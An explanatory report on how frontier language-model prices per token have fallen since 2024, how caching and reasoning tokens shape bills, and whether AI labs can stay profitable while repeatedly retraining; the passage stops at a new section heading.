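# Falling prices for frontier language models since 2024, and whether labs can afford them while they keep retraining

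## How AI labs charge for tokens and where their money goes

A large language model is a computer program, trained on very large amounts of text, that writes answers, code and other material on request. The companies that develop the most capable models, or "labs", include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek in China. They sell access by subscription and by metered use. Since 2024, the metered price of any given level of ability has fallen about tenfold a year or faster, but the price of the newest and best model has not. The labs also keep paying to replace models they released only months earlier, and some lose a great deal of money, so it is uncertain whether the low prices can last.

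A frontier model is one that is among the most capable on sale at a given date. An open-weight model is one whose parameters (the numbers set during training) anyone can download, so any firm with suitable chips can run it for customers.

### Tokens and the three list prices

Labs charge by the token, the unit of text a model reads or writes. A token may be a whole word, a piece of one or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts one token at about four characters, or three-quarters of an English word. Models divide text differently, so the same page of English can contain more tokens in one model than in another.

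Training produces a model, and inference is running that model to answer requests. Inference costs grow with every request, while the cost of training a model doesn't depend on how many customers use it.

A list price is the published charge per million tokens, and labs set separate ones for input, output and cache reads. Input is whatever the customer sends, such as instructions, documents and the conversation so far. Output is what the model writes. A cache read is input that the provider has already processed and stored, and it costs a fraction of the normal input price. The shorthand $10/$50/$1 means $10 per million tokens of new input, $50 per million of output and $1 per million of cache reads.

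Output tokens cost more than input tokens because the model generates them one at a time, each depending on the ones before it. Input tokens are all available from the start, so the chips can process them in parallel, which keeps the chips busy. For each output step, the chips have to fetch the model's parameters from memory again, which tends to take longer than the arithmetic. Providers reduce this overhead by generating answers for many customers at once, so that one fetch serves them all. The gain is limited because the chips must also read stored intermediate results for each conversation. Cache reads are cheapest because the provider has already processed those tokens and only has to store and load the results.

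The gap between input and output prices is only a rough guide to the gap in costs. On the current price lists of OpenAI and Anthropic, output costs five times as much as input. OpenAI has listed an older model, GPT-5.3, at $1.75 for input and $14 for output, a ratio of eight. DeepSeek launched V4 Flash in April 2026 at $0.14 for input and $0.28 for output, a ratio of two, according to Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*. Models and chips differ between labs, but some of the variation in these ratios probably reflects commercial choices about which customers should bear more of the cost.

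Reasoning models make the output price matter more because they write out intermediate working before they answer, and the customer pays for it. OpenAI introduced the practice with its o1 models in September 2024. Willison noted in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* that customers could not see these "reasoning tokens" but paid for them as output. Laurent (2026) found in *Reasoning Tokens and Thinking Budgets* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek all charged for reasoning at the output rate by September 2026. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, gives the example of a model that uses 3,000 reasoning tokens to produce a 300-token answer, so the customer pays for about 3,300 output tokens. At $50 per million, that costs 16.5 cents, compared with 1.5 cents for the visible answer alone.

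### The bill for one agent task

Much of the heavy use of these models now comes from agents. An agent is a model working in a loop, where it reads a file, runs a command, looks at the result and picks the next step. Each step is a separate request, and the model keeps no memory between requests, so the agent's software resends the whole conversation each time. The provider has just processed nearly all of that text, which is why caching matters so much for agents.

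An agent might use 5 million cached tokens, 100,000 tokens of fresh input and 50,000 tokens of output on a single task. The cached count is so much larger because the agent rereads the conversation at every step. If the conversation grows steadily to 150,000 tokens, its average length is 75,000, so an agent that takes 67 steps rereads about 5 million tokens in all.

Prices depend on the model. Anthropic's rate card dated August 31, *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), lists Claude Fable 5 at $10/$50/$1 and its successor, Fable 5.1, at $10/$50/$0.25. OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, lists GPT-6 Astra at the same prices as Fable 5 and the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol at $2/$10/$0.10.

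| | Tokens | At $10/$50/$1 | At $10/$50/$0.25 | At $2/$10/$0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cache reads | 5,000,000 | $5.00 | $1.25 | $0.50 |
| Fresh input | 100,000 | $1.00 | $1.00 | $0.20 |
| Output | 50,000 | $2.50 | $2.50 | $0.50 |
| Total | 5,150,000 | $8.50 | $4.75 | $1.20 |

Cached tokens are 97% of the tokens in this task but 59% of the first bill. Output is 1% of the tokens but 29% of the bill. Without caching, the same work would cost $53.50, because the lab would charge the full input price for every rereading.

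Between the first bill and the second, Anthropic cut the cache price by 75% and left its input and output prices unchanged. The total fell by 44%. Woolf estimates that this cut saves 70 to 75%, reasoning that cache reads make up 96 to 99% of "token expenditure" in coding work. But 96 to 99% fits cache reads' share of tokens rather than their share of spending. Even if 99% of the tokens were cached, with the rest split between input and output in the same proportion as here, cache reads would make up about 81% of the first bill, and the cut would save about 61%.

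Two models with the same input and output prices can still differ in cost because of their cache prices. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the company's current top model at $8/$40/$0.20, and OpenAI charges $8/$40/$0.40 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The task would cost $3.80 on Anthropic's model and $4.80 on OpenAI's.

The table leaves out some surcharges and discounts. Both labs charge extra to put text into the cache. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price for five minutes of storage and twice the input price for an hour. Storing the 100,000 fresh tokens would add 25 cents to the first bill for five minutes, or a dollar for an hour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also lists double input and cache rates for prompts above 272,000 tokens. Both labs take half off for batch work, which customers submit in bulk and do not need straight away.

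For these reasons, list prices are a poor guide to what customers pay per token. The effective price is the average paid per million tokens after accounting for discounts, caching and customers' choice of models. In the first bill, it is $1.65 for a model with list prices of $10 and $50.

Models also differ in how many tokens they use for the same task. OpenAI advises customers to compare the total cost of finishing a task, because a model with a lower price per token may write more output or do more reasoning. GPT-6.1 Sol would have to use about seven times as many tokens of every kind as Fable 5 before its bill was as high. When two models are closer in price, a difference in token use could easily change which one is cheaper. Cost per task accounts for both price and token count, but not for how well each model did the work. Comparisons over time therefore often use the price at constant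 capability, which is the lowest price at which a customer can get a fixed score on a benchmark (a standard test of ability) at a given date.

### A lab's accounts, line by line

Customers' payments are the lab's revenue. The research group Epoch AI has estimated Anthropic's main expenses for 2025.

| Line | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.5 |
| Cost of serving customers (inference) | −2.7 |
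| Gross profit | 1.8 |
| R&D compute | −4.1 |
| Staff | −2.9 |
| Operating result | −5.2 |

The cost of serving is mostly the chips, power and data centres that run the models for customers. Gross profit is revenue minus this cost, and gross margin is gross profit as a share of revenue, here 1.8 divided by 4.5, or 40%. That leaves 40 cents of each dollar of revenue to pay for everything else.

The next cost to subtract is R&D compute, the computing a lab uses to develop models. It includes experiments, the generation of training data and failed runs, as well as the final training run of a new model. In this example, R&D compute alone was more than twice the gross profit. Subtracting staff costs as well leaves the operating result, in this case a loss of $5.2 billion.

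These figures are estimates from press reports. Epoch AI calculated the $2.7 billion for serving from a reported margin of 40%. The three cost lines add up to the total expenses of $9.7 billion, with no separate line for offices or marketing, so the staff line probably includes some of those costs. The Chinese labs MiniMax and Z.ai had to publish detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026, so Epoch AI could list their other costs separately.

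Gross margin also depends on how a lab classifies the cost of serving free users. Suppose a lab takes in $100 and spends $40 on serving paying customers and $20 on serving free users. Its gross margin is 40% if it counts the $20 as a cost of serving and 60% if it counts the $20 as marketing, though its total spending is the same. This choice also affects outside estimates. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, a study of the economics of OpenAI's GPT-5, revised their figures in March 2026, partly because their estimate of sales and marketing had included the computing for free users.

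Anthropic publishes a different measure, compute efficiency, which is revenue divided by total spending on computing infrastructure. That spending covers more than serving customers, and Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts it at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. The investor research site Sacra points out that the ratio cannot substitute for a gross margin. On the 2025 estimates above, revenue was about 0.66 times total computing spending while the gross margin was 40%, so a lab can profit on each token it sells and still take in less than it spends on computing.

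Operating results also need careful reading because companies often publish an "adjusted" version beside the ordinary one. Anthropic's adjusted figures leave out share-based pay and non-cash charitable contributions. Sacra lists both an adjusted operating margin of 15% and an unadjusted operating loss of $567 million for the company's third quarter of 2026.

### Retraining, and the difference between lasting prices and lasting labs

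Retraining means developing a successor to a model, either from scratch or by further training an existing one. Its cost, unlike that of serving, does not depend on sales. A lab that serves half as many tokens can eventually use fewer chips for inference, but its next model will cost just as much to develop. Many labs also sign non-cancellable commitments, which are contracts for computing capacity that they must pay for whether or not they use it. These make part of the cost of serving fixed too.

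Retraining can also cause a lab to lose money even when each of its models earns back its cost. Suppose a lab spends $1 billion developing a model and earns $2 billion of gross profit from it the following year, so that the model alone has made $1 billion. If the lab spends $3 billion on the successor that same year, it reports a loss of $1 billion before staff costs. Sevilla and colleagues discuss this view of the business, which they trace to Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. The argument holds only if the successor also earns back its larger cost.

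Whether low AI prices can last is a separate question from whether a particular lab can. A low price can last if some provider can serve an equally capable model at that price without losing money on each token, which depends on the cost of inference. A lab can last if its gross profit on all the tokens it sells eventually covers R&D compute, staff and its commitments, and if investors are willing to fund the shortfall until then.

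Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) predicts that the cost of AI will keep falling, but that customers will have to spend more in total for the labs to become profitable. Both can happen, because if the price per token falls by 90%, a lab's revenue still grows as long as customers buy more than ten times as many tokens.

Low prices could last even if the lab that first offered them fails. If the developer of an open-weight model goes bankrupt, other firms still have the parameters and can keep serving the model at the cost of inference, because they have no development costs to recover. A lab with a closed model might instead save itself by raising prices, if its customers had no alternative. Further price cuts are less secure than existing ones. Better chips and software can make an existing model cheaper to run, but part of the fall since 2024 has come from new models that do the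 same work with less computing, and someone has to pay to develop those.

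## How far prices have fallen since 2024

OpenAI's best reasoning model cost $60 per million output tokens at the end of 2024, $8 in the middle of 2025 and $50 in September 2026. Customers who needed only a fixed level of ability could pay less each time a lab released a cheaper model that reached it.

### List prices of leading models

The table gives list prices in dollars per million tokens. The last column shows what the agent task from the previous section, which consists mostly of cache reads, would cost at those prices. The 2024 and 2025 prices are those the labs announced at the time. The prices for June to September 2026 come from a timeline by Woolf. The November prices for OpenAI's models come from *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026) and *GPT-6.2 Sol API Pricing & Speed* (2026), both by the price tracker ModelIndex.

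| Date | Model | Input | Output | Cache read | Agent task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | OpenAI o1 | 15.00 | 60.00 | 7.50 | $42.00 |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | 0.55 | 2.19 | 0.14 | $0.86 |
| April 2025 | OpenAI o3 | 10.00 | 40.00 | 2.50 | $15.50 |
| June 2025 | OpenAI o3, after its price cut | 2.00 | 8.00 | 0.50 | $3.10 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 1.25 | 10.00 | 0.125 | $1.25 |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.00 | 25.00 | 0.50 | $4.25 |
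| By June 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 5.00 | 30.00 | 0.50 | $4.50 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 10.00 | 50.00 | 1.00 | $8.50 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 10.00 | 50.00 | 1.00 | $8.50 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.00 | 10.00 | 0.10 | $1.20 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 8.00 | 40.00 | 0.40 | $4.80 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.00 | 10.00 | 0.10 | $1.20 |
| On sale in December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 8.00 | 40.00 | 0.20 | $3.80 |

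OpenAI's output price fell 87% between o1 and the June 2025 cut to o3. DeepSeek was already charging less than that in January 2025 for R1, an open-weight model that it reported to be about as good as o1. The 2025 low in frontier prices is less clear if Anthropic's models count as the best on sale, because Anthropic was charging $75 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.1 before it released Opus 4.5 at $25.

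Prices then rose as both labs added larger models at the top of their ranges. By September 2026, both labs' best models cost $50 per million output tokens, five times the price of GPT-5 a year earlier. The price fell to $40 with the November models.

The cost of running agents on the top models has fallen much more since 2024 than output prices have. GPT-6 Astra's output price was only 17% below o1's, but its cache reads cost $1 instead of $7.50, so the agent task would have cost $8.50 instead of $42. Nearly all of the saving comes from the cache price. The comparison assumes both models use the same number of tokens, which they probably would not. Even with that saving, the task would have cost nearly seven times as much on GPT-6 Astra as on GPT-5.

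Meanwhile, matching a model already on sale kept getting cheaper. Woolf judged GPT-6.1 Sol comparable to GPT-6 Astra, which had come out 26 days earlier at five times the price. Prices fell further for the smallest models. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Luna in June 2026 at $6 per million output tokens and cut the price to $1.20 in July, partly because of pressure from competitors. In September it replaced that model with GPT-6 Luna at $0.50, a twelfth of the June price. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Luna also did better on benchmarks than its predecessor. OpenAI attributed the lower price to improvements in inference and caching.

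### How researchers measure the price of a fixed ability

To measure the price at constant capability, researchers choose a benchmark score and then find, for each later date, the cheapest available model that scores at least as well. They fit a line to the logarithm of that lowest price over time, and the slope gives the rate of decline.

In March 2025, Epoch AI's *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on six benchmarks. It averaged each model's input and output prices, weighted three to one, so GPT-4's list prices of $30 and $60 per million tokens became $37.50. On one of the benchmarks, GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology, GPT-4 scored 33% in March 2023. GPT-4 Turbo beat that score at $15 in November 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku matched it at $0.50 in March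 2024, and Microsoft's small Phi 4 model beat it at $0.12 that December. The lowest price had fallen about 310-fold in 21 months, or 27-fold a year. Epoch AI reported 40-fold a year because its fitted line did not have to pass through the first and last prices.

Across all the scores in the study, prices fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The top of this range deserves little weight. In Epoch AI's published data, it comes from the price of matching GPT-4o's 53% on the same science test, with a trend line fitted to only four models from seven months of 2024. The price fell about 60-fold in those months, from $7.50 to $0.12, and a rate near 900-fold assumes that it would have kept falling at that pace for a full year.

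Epoch AI warned at the time that the fastest declines were recent and might not persist. Its *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) adds that the 2025 study did not account for reasoning models and was probably unusually vulnerable to contamination, in which test questions leak into a model's training data. Omitting reasoning models matters because a price per token does not reflect how many tokens a model uses to reason.

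Epoch AI's current estimate avoids this by using the cost per question. Roodman and Bye (2026) report in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the lowest cost of reaching a given score fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. The annual fall was 16- to 19-fold for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold for games. The full report, Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), covers the period since 2023. Gundlach, Lynch, Mertens and colleagues (2025) estimate a smaller annual fall of 5- to 10-fold in *The Price of Progress*.

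### Why single milestones fall faster than the average

Roodman and Bye give the example of a 75% score on GPQA Diamond. In January 2025, the first of OpenAI's o3 models could reach that score at an average cost of 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached it for 0.04 cents a question. The cost fell 725-fold, while a rate of 13-fold a year would give a fall of only about 47-fold over 18 months.

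Part of the difference comes from how long ago a model first reached the score. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later, the rate is down to 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. They suggest that the early drop is steep because a lab can charge a premium for a new ability only briefly, until competitors catch up. If the decline slows evenly between those two rates, a score would become about 135 times cheaper in its first 18 months. The average of 13-fold a year is lower because it includes older scores, whose prices fall more slowly.

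The rest of the difference may come from a single price cut. OpenAI lowered all of Luna's list prices by 80% on July 30, 2026, one day short of 18 months after the starting date in January 2025. A cost of 0.04 cents a question also fits the new prices much better, because at the launch price it would have bought fewer than 70 output tokens, even with free input. At the launch prices, the cost would have fallen about 145-fold, close to what the age of the milestone alone would predict.

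The lowest price moves in steps because it changes only when a lab releases a cheaper model or cuts a price. A measurement that ends just after a large step will show a faster fall than one that ends just before it. Averaging over many scores and dates reduces this effect, so 13-fold a year is a better guide than any single example.

### A slower fall in the typical list price

Epoch AI's method follows the cheapest model that is good enough. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, asked instead how list prices had changed across the market as a whole. Zhu combined 4,605 scores from 64 benchmarks into one measure of capability per model, then fitted this equation to the models' monthly list prices:

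log *p* = α + β*θ* + *δ*ₜ + error

Here *p* is a model's price per token in month *t* and *θ* is its capability. The coefficient β measures how much price rises with capability, and *δ*ₜ is the general price level in month *t* after controlling for capability. A fall in *δ*ₜ means the same capability has become cheaper.

On this measure, prices fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% confidence interval of 10% to 59%. Zhu also tried other ways of handling errors in the capability scores and left out benchmarks that showed signs of contamination, which gave central estimates between 29% and 59%. All of these estimates are far below Epoch AI's figure of 92% a year, a 13-fold fall.

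The fall came from new models. Zhu found that the price of a model already on sale dropped by only 7% a year, and the average list price of everything on sale rose slightly. Customers got more for their money by moving to newer models, but saved very little if they stayed with an old one. Half of the total decline came in February 2025, when DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini entered the data, and September 2025, when GPT-5 mini and nano did. Zhu found no fall from January to July 2026, although the uncertainty allows for one of up to 17% over those months. The data end just before OpenAI's price cut for Luna and the cheaper models released in September.

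The two estimates use different methods. Zhu's index gives little-used models the same weight as popular ones, and it measures the price per token, so it misses any saving from shorter answers. The weighting seems to matter a great deal. For 56 models with 2025 usage data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to many labs' models, Zhu found that the price at constant capability fell about 7-fold a year when all models counted equally, and more than 20-fold when they were weighted by the number of tokens they processed. The data cover one marketplace in one year, and its users probably switch models more readily than most companies do, but the result suggests that the models developers used most got cheaper at roughly Epoch AI's rate.

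Zhu also tried to build an index of the price per completed task but could not establish whether that price had fallen. The token counts came from one set of measurements in summer 2026 and covered only 14 of the 87 models that Epoch AI had found to be the cheapest at some level of performance. Zhu withdrew the finding on this point that appeared in an earlier version, so the result neither supports nor contradicts Epoch AI's. Epoch AI's figure is the more relevant of the two for a buyer who is willing to switch.

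### Do harder tasks keep costs high?

Falling prices for old abilities would matter less if customers kept moving to harder work that needed ever more tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord raised this possibility in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* in December 2025. He used data from METR, a research group that measures the length of the software tasks an agent can complete half the time, based on how long they take a person. Ord divided the cost of running the agent on such a task by the task's length in hours, which gives an hourly cost to compare with a human engineer's rate of $120.

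Every model had a task length at which it was cheapest per hour. This lowest rate ranged from 40 cents for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3. The hourly rate rose on longer tasks. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on tasks of 45 minutes and $120 an hour on tasks of two hours. The rate for o3 reached $350 an hour on tasks of an hour and a half, the longest it could manage. Models that could manage longer tasks tended to have higher hourly rates, which Ord took as moderate evidence that the hourly cost of the best agents was rising exponentially.

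Those numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. Ord had few models to compare, did not plot their costs against their release dates, and noted that METR seemed to have estimated the costs of OpenAI's models from those of o1. The table above shows that by June 2025, o3's list prices for input, output and cache reads were all at least 7.5 times lower than o1's. If METR used o1's list prices, o3's $350 an hour would have been no more than about $47 at those lower prices, well below the human rate.

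Ord has also argued that training by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from the results, helps mainly by letting the model make good use of longer outputs. If so, customers pay for the improvement every time they use the model, whereas a lab can spread the cost of training over all its users. In a February 2026 reply, Epoch AI agreed that harder tasks often need more steps and that the first model to complete one may be expensive to run, but disputed that the cost would stay high.

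Its main example was FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 reached about the same score with 5 million. Token use fell almost ninefold in those eight months, but each token from the newer model cost about three times as much, so the total cost fell roughly threefold. Comparing list prices alone would have suggested that the work had become more expensive.

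Epoch AI estimated that the cost of a given ability generally falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. At the upper rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later. Epoch AI also cautioned that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in general use, and that there may be a minimum size below which a model cannot act as a capable agent.

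Ord and Epoch AI partly addressed different questions. Ord compared successive models on the hardest tasks each could do, while Epoch AI tracked the cost of reaching a given score over time. Both trends can hold at once, so a company that always gives agents the longest tasks they can handle may see its bills rise even as the tasks it ran last year get cheaper.

The price lists of autumn 2026 fit Epoch AI's view of how quickly the cost of a given ability falls, if GPT-6.1 Sol is about as good as GPT-6 Astra, as Woolf judged from using both. Sol's input and output tokens cost a fifth as much as Astra's, and its cache reads cost a tenth as much. A task that used the same tokens on both models would therefore cost between 10% and 20% as much on Sol, and the agent task in the table would cost 14% as much. Shorter outputs may add to these savings, since OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and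 Sol* says the company's November models get better results with fewer output tokens.

A low list price does not guarantee a low cost per task, however. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Zou, 2026) tested eight reasoning models on 12 kinds of task, including competition mathematics, coding and agent work. In 32% of the comparisons between two models, the one with the lower list price cost more in total, in one case 28 times as much. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a list price 80% below GPT-5.4's, but its total cost was 38% higher, which implies that it used about seven times as many tokens. Costs are also hard to predict for a single model. When Zou repeated a query, the number of reasoning tokens varied by a factor of up to 9.7.

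### What customers pay on average

Two indexes track the effective price, which is what customers actually pay rather than what they could pay based on list prices or benchmark costs. Silicon Data's LLM Token Expenditure Index weights prices by the number of tokens sold. The index from Ramp, a spending-management platform, covers what businesses pay OpenAI and Anthropic. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) gives readings for October 22.

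| Index | Peak in 2026 | October 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Data | $2.07, late May | Just under $1 | −54% |
| Ramp | $1.22, late February | About $0.63 | −48% |

Data from Vercel, whose gateway connects software developers to many models, also show a decline. The average cost per token in October was 43% of its April level, according to Woolf.

In early September, businesses were paying OpenAI an average of 48 cents per million tokens and Anthropic 90 cents, according to Ramp figures reported in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026). OpenAI's average had fallen 38% since August 1 and Anthropic's 22%. Roytburg puts the peak of the combined index at $1.15 in March, slightly lower and later than Phillips does, so Ramp may have revised its data between the two reports.

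These averages can fall even if no lab changes a price. The agent task in the table works out at $1.65 per million tokens on GPT-6 Astra and 23 cents on GPT-6.1 Sol. If customers who had used only Astra moved half their tokens to Sol, their average price would fall 43%, to 94 cents. Something like this happened over the summer. The share of usage going to frontier models on Ramp's platform fell from about 53% in early August to 45% in September. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, told Roytburg that companies were setting cheaper models as the default for their staff. Steve Hou, Silicon Data's head of research, also pointed to customers moving to open-weight models, but that shift cannot directly explain the fall in Ramp's index, which covers only OpenAI and Anthropic.

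The effective price can rise when customers switch to more expensive models. Roytburg notes that Anthropic's average price jumped when it launched Fable 5, and OpenAI's when it launched Sol, before both fell back. No existing ability had become more expensive at either launch.

Caching also lowers the average price, even when customers don't save money. Chris Clark, OpenRouter's chief operating officer, told Phillips that longer agent sessions were lowering prices because so much of their input is cached. Suppose an agent on GPT-6 Astra takes more steps and rereads 10 million cached tokens instead of 5 million, with the same fresh input and output. The average price falls 19%, from $1.65 to $1.33 per million tokens, but the bill rises 59%, from $8.50 to $13.50.

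The indexes therefore combine list-price cuts, switches to cheaper models and a growing share of cached tokens, and the published figures do not separate the three. The fall of about half since the spring is good evidence that labs now collect less per token processed, but weaker evidence about the price of a given level of ability, which Epoch AI's method measures more directly.

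## Three views on whether low prices can last

Labs now collect roughly half as much per token as they did in the spring of 2026, and they still have to pay for new models. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic argue that each model earns back its own cost, and that labs lose money only because they are investing in larger successors. Critics such as the newsletter writer Ed Zitron reply that a lab can never stop investing, because competitors take away a model's profits within months. Other writers expect prices to stay low whichever labs survive, because open-weight models remain available and large technology companies can pay for AI with profits from their other businesses.

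### Each model pays for itself

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the argument in 2025 on Cheeky Pint, Stripe co-founder John Collison's podcast. In his simplified example, a lab spends $100 million training a model in 2023. In 2024 it earns $200 million of revenue from that model and spends $1 billion on the next. In 2025 it earns $2 billion from the second model and spends $10 billion on a third.

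| Year | Revenue from the model on sale | Cost of training the next model | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0 | $100 million | −$100 million |
| 2024 | $200 million | $1 billion | −$800 million |
| 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | −$8 billion |

The company's losses grow about tenfold a year, even though each model on sale brings in twice what it cost to train. Amodei suggested thinking of each model as a separate company, with the lab collecting the profits of one while it founds another that costs ten times as much. He compared this to a drug firm that succeeds with one drug, then develops ten, and then a hundred.

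Amodei left the cost of inference out of this example and assumed that the model would still be profitable. That requires a gross margin above 50%, because revenue is only twice the training cost. At Anthropic's estimated 2025 margin of 40%, a model that cost $1 billion to train and brought in $2 billion would earn $800 million in gross profit and lose $200 million overall. Collison suggested that models earned back their cost in nine to twelve months. Amodei would not confirm any figure, but said the business looked "very viable" when viewed model by model.

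In February 2026 Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that "each model makes money, but the company loses money." In his example, which includes inference, a model costs $1 billion to train and $1 billion to serve, and it earns $4 billion of revenue. Its gross profit is $3 billion, or $2 billion after the training cost. But while the model earns that $3 billion, the lab spends $10 billion on its successor, so the company loses $7 billion.

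A simple condition covers both examples. Let *C* be the cost of developing a model, *G* the gross profit it earns over its life, and *g* the cost of its successor as a multiple of its own. The model is worthwhile when

*G* > *C*

If the lab develops the successor while the model is on sale, it earns *G* and spends *gC* in the same period. Its result, before staff and other costs, is

*G* − *gC* = *C*(*G*/*C* − *g*)

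The company makes a profit only when *G*/*C* is greater than *g*. In the 2025 example, *G*/*C* is 2 (ignoring inference) and *g* is 10, so the lab loses eight times what the current model cost. In the 2026 version, *G*/*C* is 3 and the lab loses seven times the cost. When *G*/*C* is between 1 and *g*, every model earns more than it cost, but the company still loses money. The two conditions are the same when *g* is 1, because a successor then costs the same as the model it replaces.

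Amodei therefore needs *G*/*C* to hold up as models get more expensive, and he needs *g* to come down. In support of the first, he told Collison that spending ten times as much on a model might take it from the level of a bright undergraduate to that of a bright PhD student, and that a pharmaceutical company would often say the improvement was worth about ten times as much. He said he had seen this pattern so far, and that Anthropic's revenue had grown from about $100 million in 2023, its first year of sales, to about $1 billion in 2024. This record does not establish that customers will pay ten times as much again for the next improvement.

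He gave Patel two reasons to expect *g* to fall. First, the size of the economy would eventually limit spending on new models, because computing for AI was growing about threefold a year and he thought even very capable AI might raise economic growth only to 10 or 20% a year. Second, the returns to training compute diminish, so a lab that already spends $50 billion a year on research might get more from putting its next $20 billion into serving customers or hiring engineers.

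A lab could become profitable quickly once its spending levelled off. Suppose the lab in the 2025 example spent $10 billion again in 2026, while the model it had just trained brought in $20 billion. Its profit would be $10 billion, more than the $8.9 billion it had lost over the previous three years. But if customers paid only $5 billion for that model, the lab would lose another $5 billion. Amodei acknowledged this risk to Collison, saying that if models stop improving, a lab may have to absorb a one-time loss on a model that cost a great deal and earned nothing.

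In the Patel interview he also sketched the accounts of a lab whose spending has settled down. The lab spends $100 billion a year on computing, half to serve customers and half for training. Customers pay it $150 billion, so it makes a profit of $50 billion. Because it must order the computing in advance, its profit depends on how well it predicts demand. If demand is lower than expected, the lab uses the spare chips for research, so it gets stronger models but a smaller profit.

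On these numbers, revenue could fall a third short of the forecast, to $100 billion, before the lab lost money. An error in timing would do far more damage while demand is growing quickly. If the lab had planned for demand to grow tenfold in a year and the growth came a year late, it would take in $15 billion against a bill of $100 billion. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei gave this kind of risk as his reason for ordering computing more cautiously than the largest technology companies. Anthropic's results changed quickly in 2026, from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

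Patel asked why competition would not eventually push margins to zero, since the three leading labs were already losing money. Amodei replied that the capital and expertise needed to enter the business would limit it to three or four firms, as in cloud computing, and that models differ from each other more than cloud services do. He referred to the Cournot model, a standard economic description of a market with few sellers, in which each firm chooses how much to sell given what the others are selling. With *n* identical firms, their gross margin settles at

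(*p* − *c*)/*p* = 1/(*nε*)

Here *p* is the price, *c* is the cost of serving one more unit, and *ε* is the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Three identical firms facing an elasticity of 1 would have a margin of 33%. They could reach the 67% margin of the lab in Amodei's sketch only if the elasticity were 0.5. At that elasticity, customers spend less in total when prices fall, but the labs are counting on them to spend more. Firms with distinctive products can earn higher margins than this formula gives. Amodei's argument therefore depends heavily on labs keeping their models different from one another, because having few competitors would not be enough.

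Amodei conceded that entry would become much easier if AI models could develop new models themselves. Patel thought he already saw signs of this, because improvements in AI methods spread between firms faster than almost any other technology. Amodei answered that such a change would remove the barriers to entry in every industry at once, and that it was still far off.

### Altman's version and its outside supporters

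Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, makes a similar case. "We're profitable on inference," he told reporters at a dinner in August 2025, according to Axios' *Sam Altman* (2025). He said OpenAI would be "a very profitable company" without the cost of training, but added that it would always be training another model.

Altman's claim about inference may have been slightly early. The commenter 827a on the forum Hacker News quoted an account, apparently by a New York Times journalist, in which Altman turned to Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, to confirm it. Lightcap answered, "we're pretty close." Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* confirms that Lightcap was at the August dinner, but the quotation is second-hand. Lightcap's answer would also fit a margin on serving that was near zero and improving.

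In a December 2025 interview, *Sam Altman on OpenAI's Plan to Win* (Kantrowitz, 2025), Altman said he expects OpenAI to become profitable as inference takes up more of its computing and "eventually subsumes the training expense." Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Explains OpenAI's Bet On Profitability* quotes the exchange, in which Alex Kantrowitz cited reports that OpenAI would lose about $120 billion before turning a profit in 2028 or 2029. In the terms used above, Altman expects *G* to catch up with *gC*, and he expects investors to cover the difference until it does.

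He also said it would be reasonable to worry if OpenAI had a lot of computing power that it could not sell at a profit. That test would miss some kinds of trouble, because a lab can be short of computing power and still lose money indefinitely if it uses too much of it to develop models that never earn back their cost.

Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, has supported the labs' case. In 2026 he told Dwarkesh Patel (no relation) that a lab could spend $10 on inference capacity, take in $50 and put the $40 difference into training. Such a lab would spend four times as much on training as on inference and break even before staff costs. SemiAnalysis also expected Anthropic to use its margins to pay for new models that would extend its lead. Both opinions come from the same firm, so they count as one endorsement.

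### Competition consumes the profit

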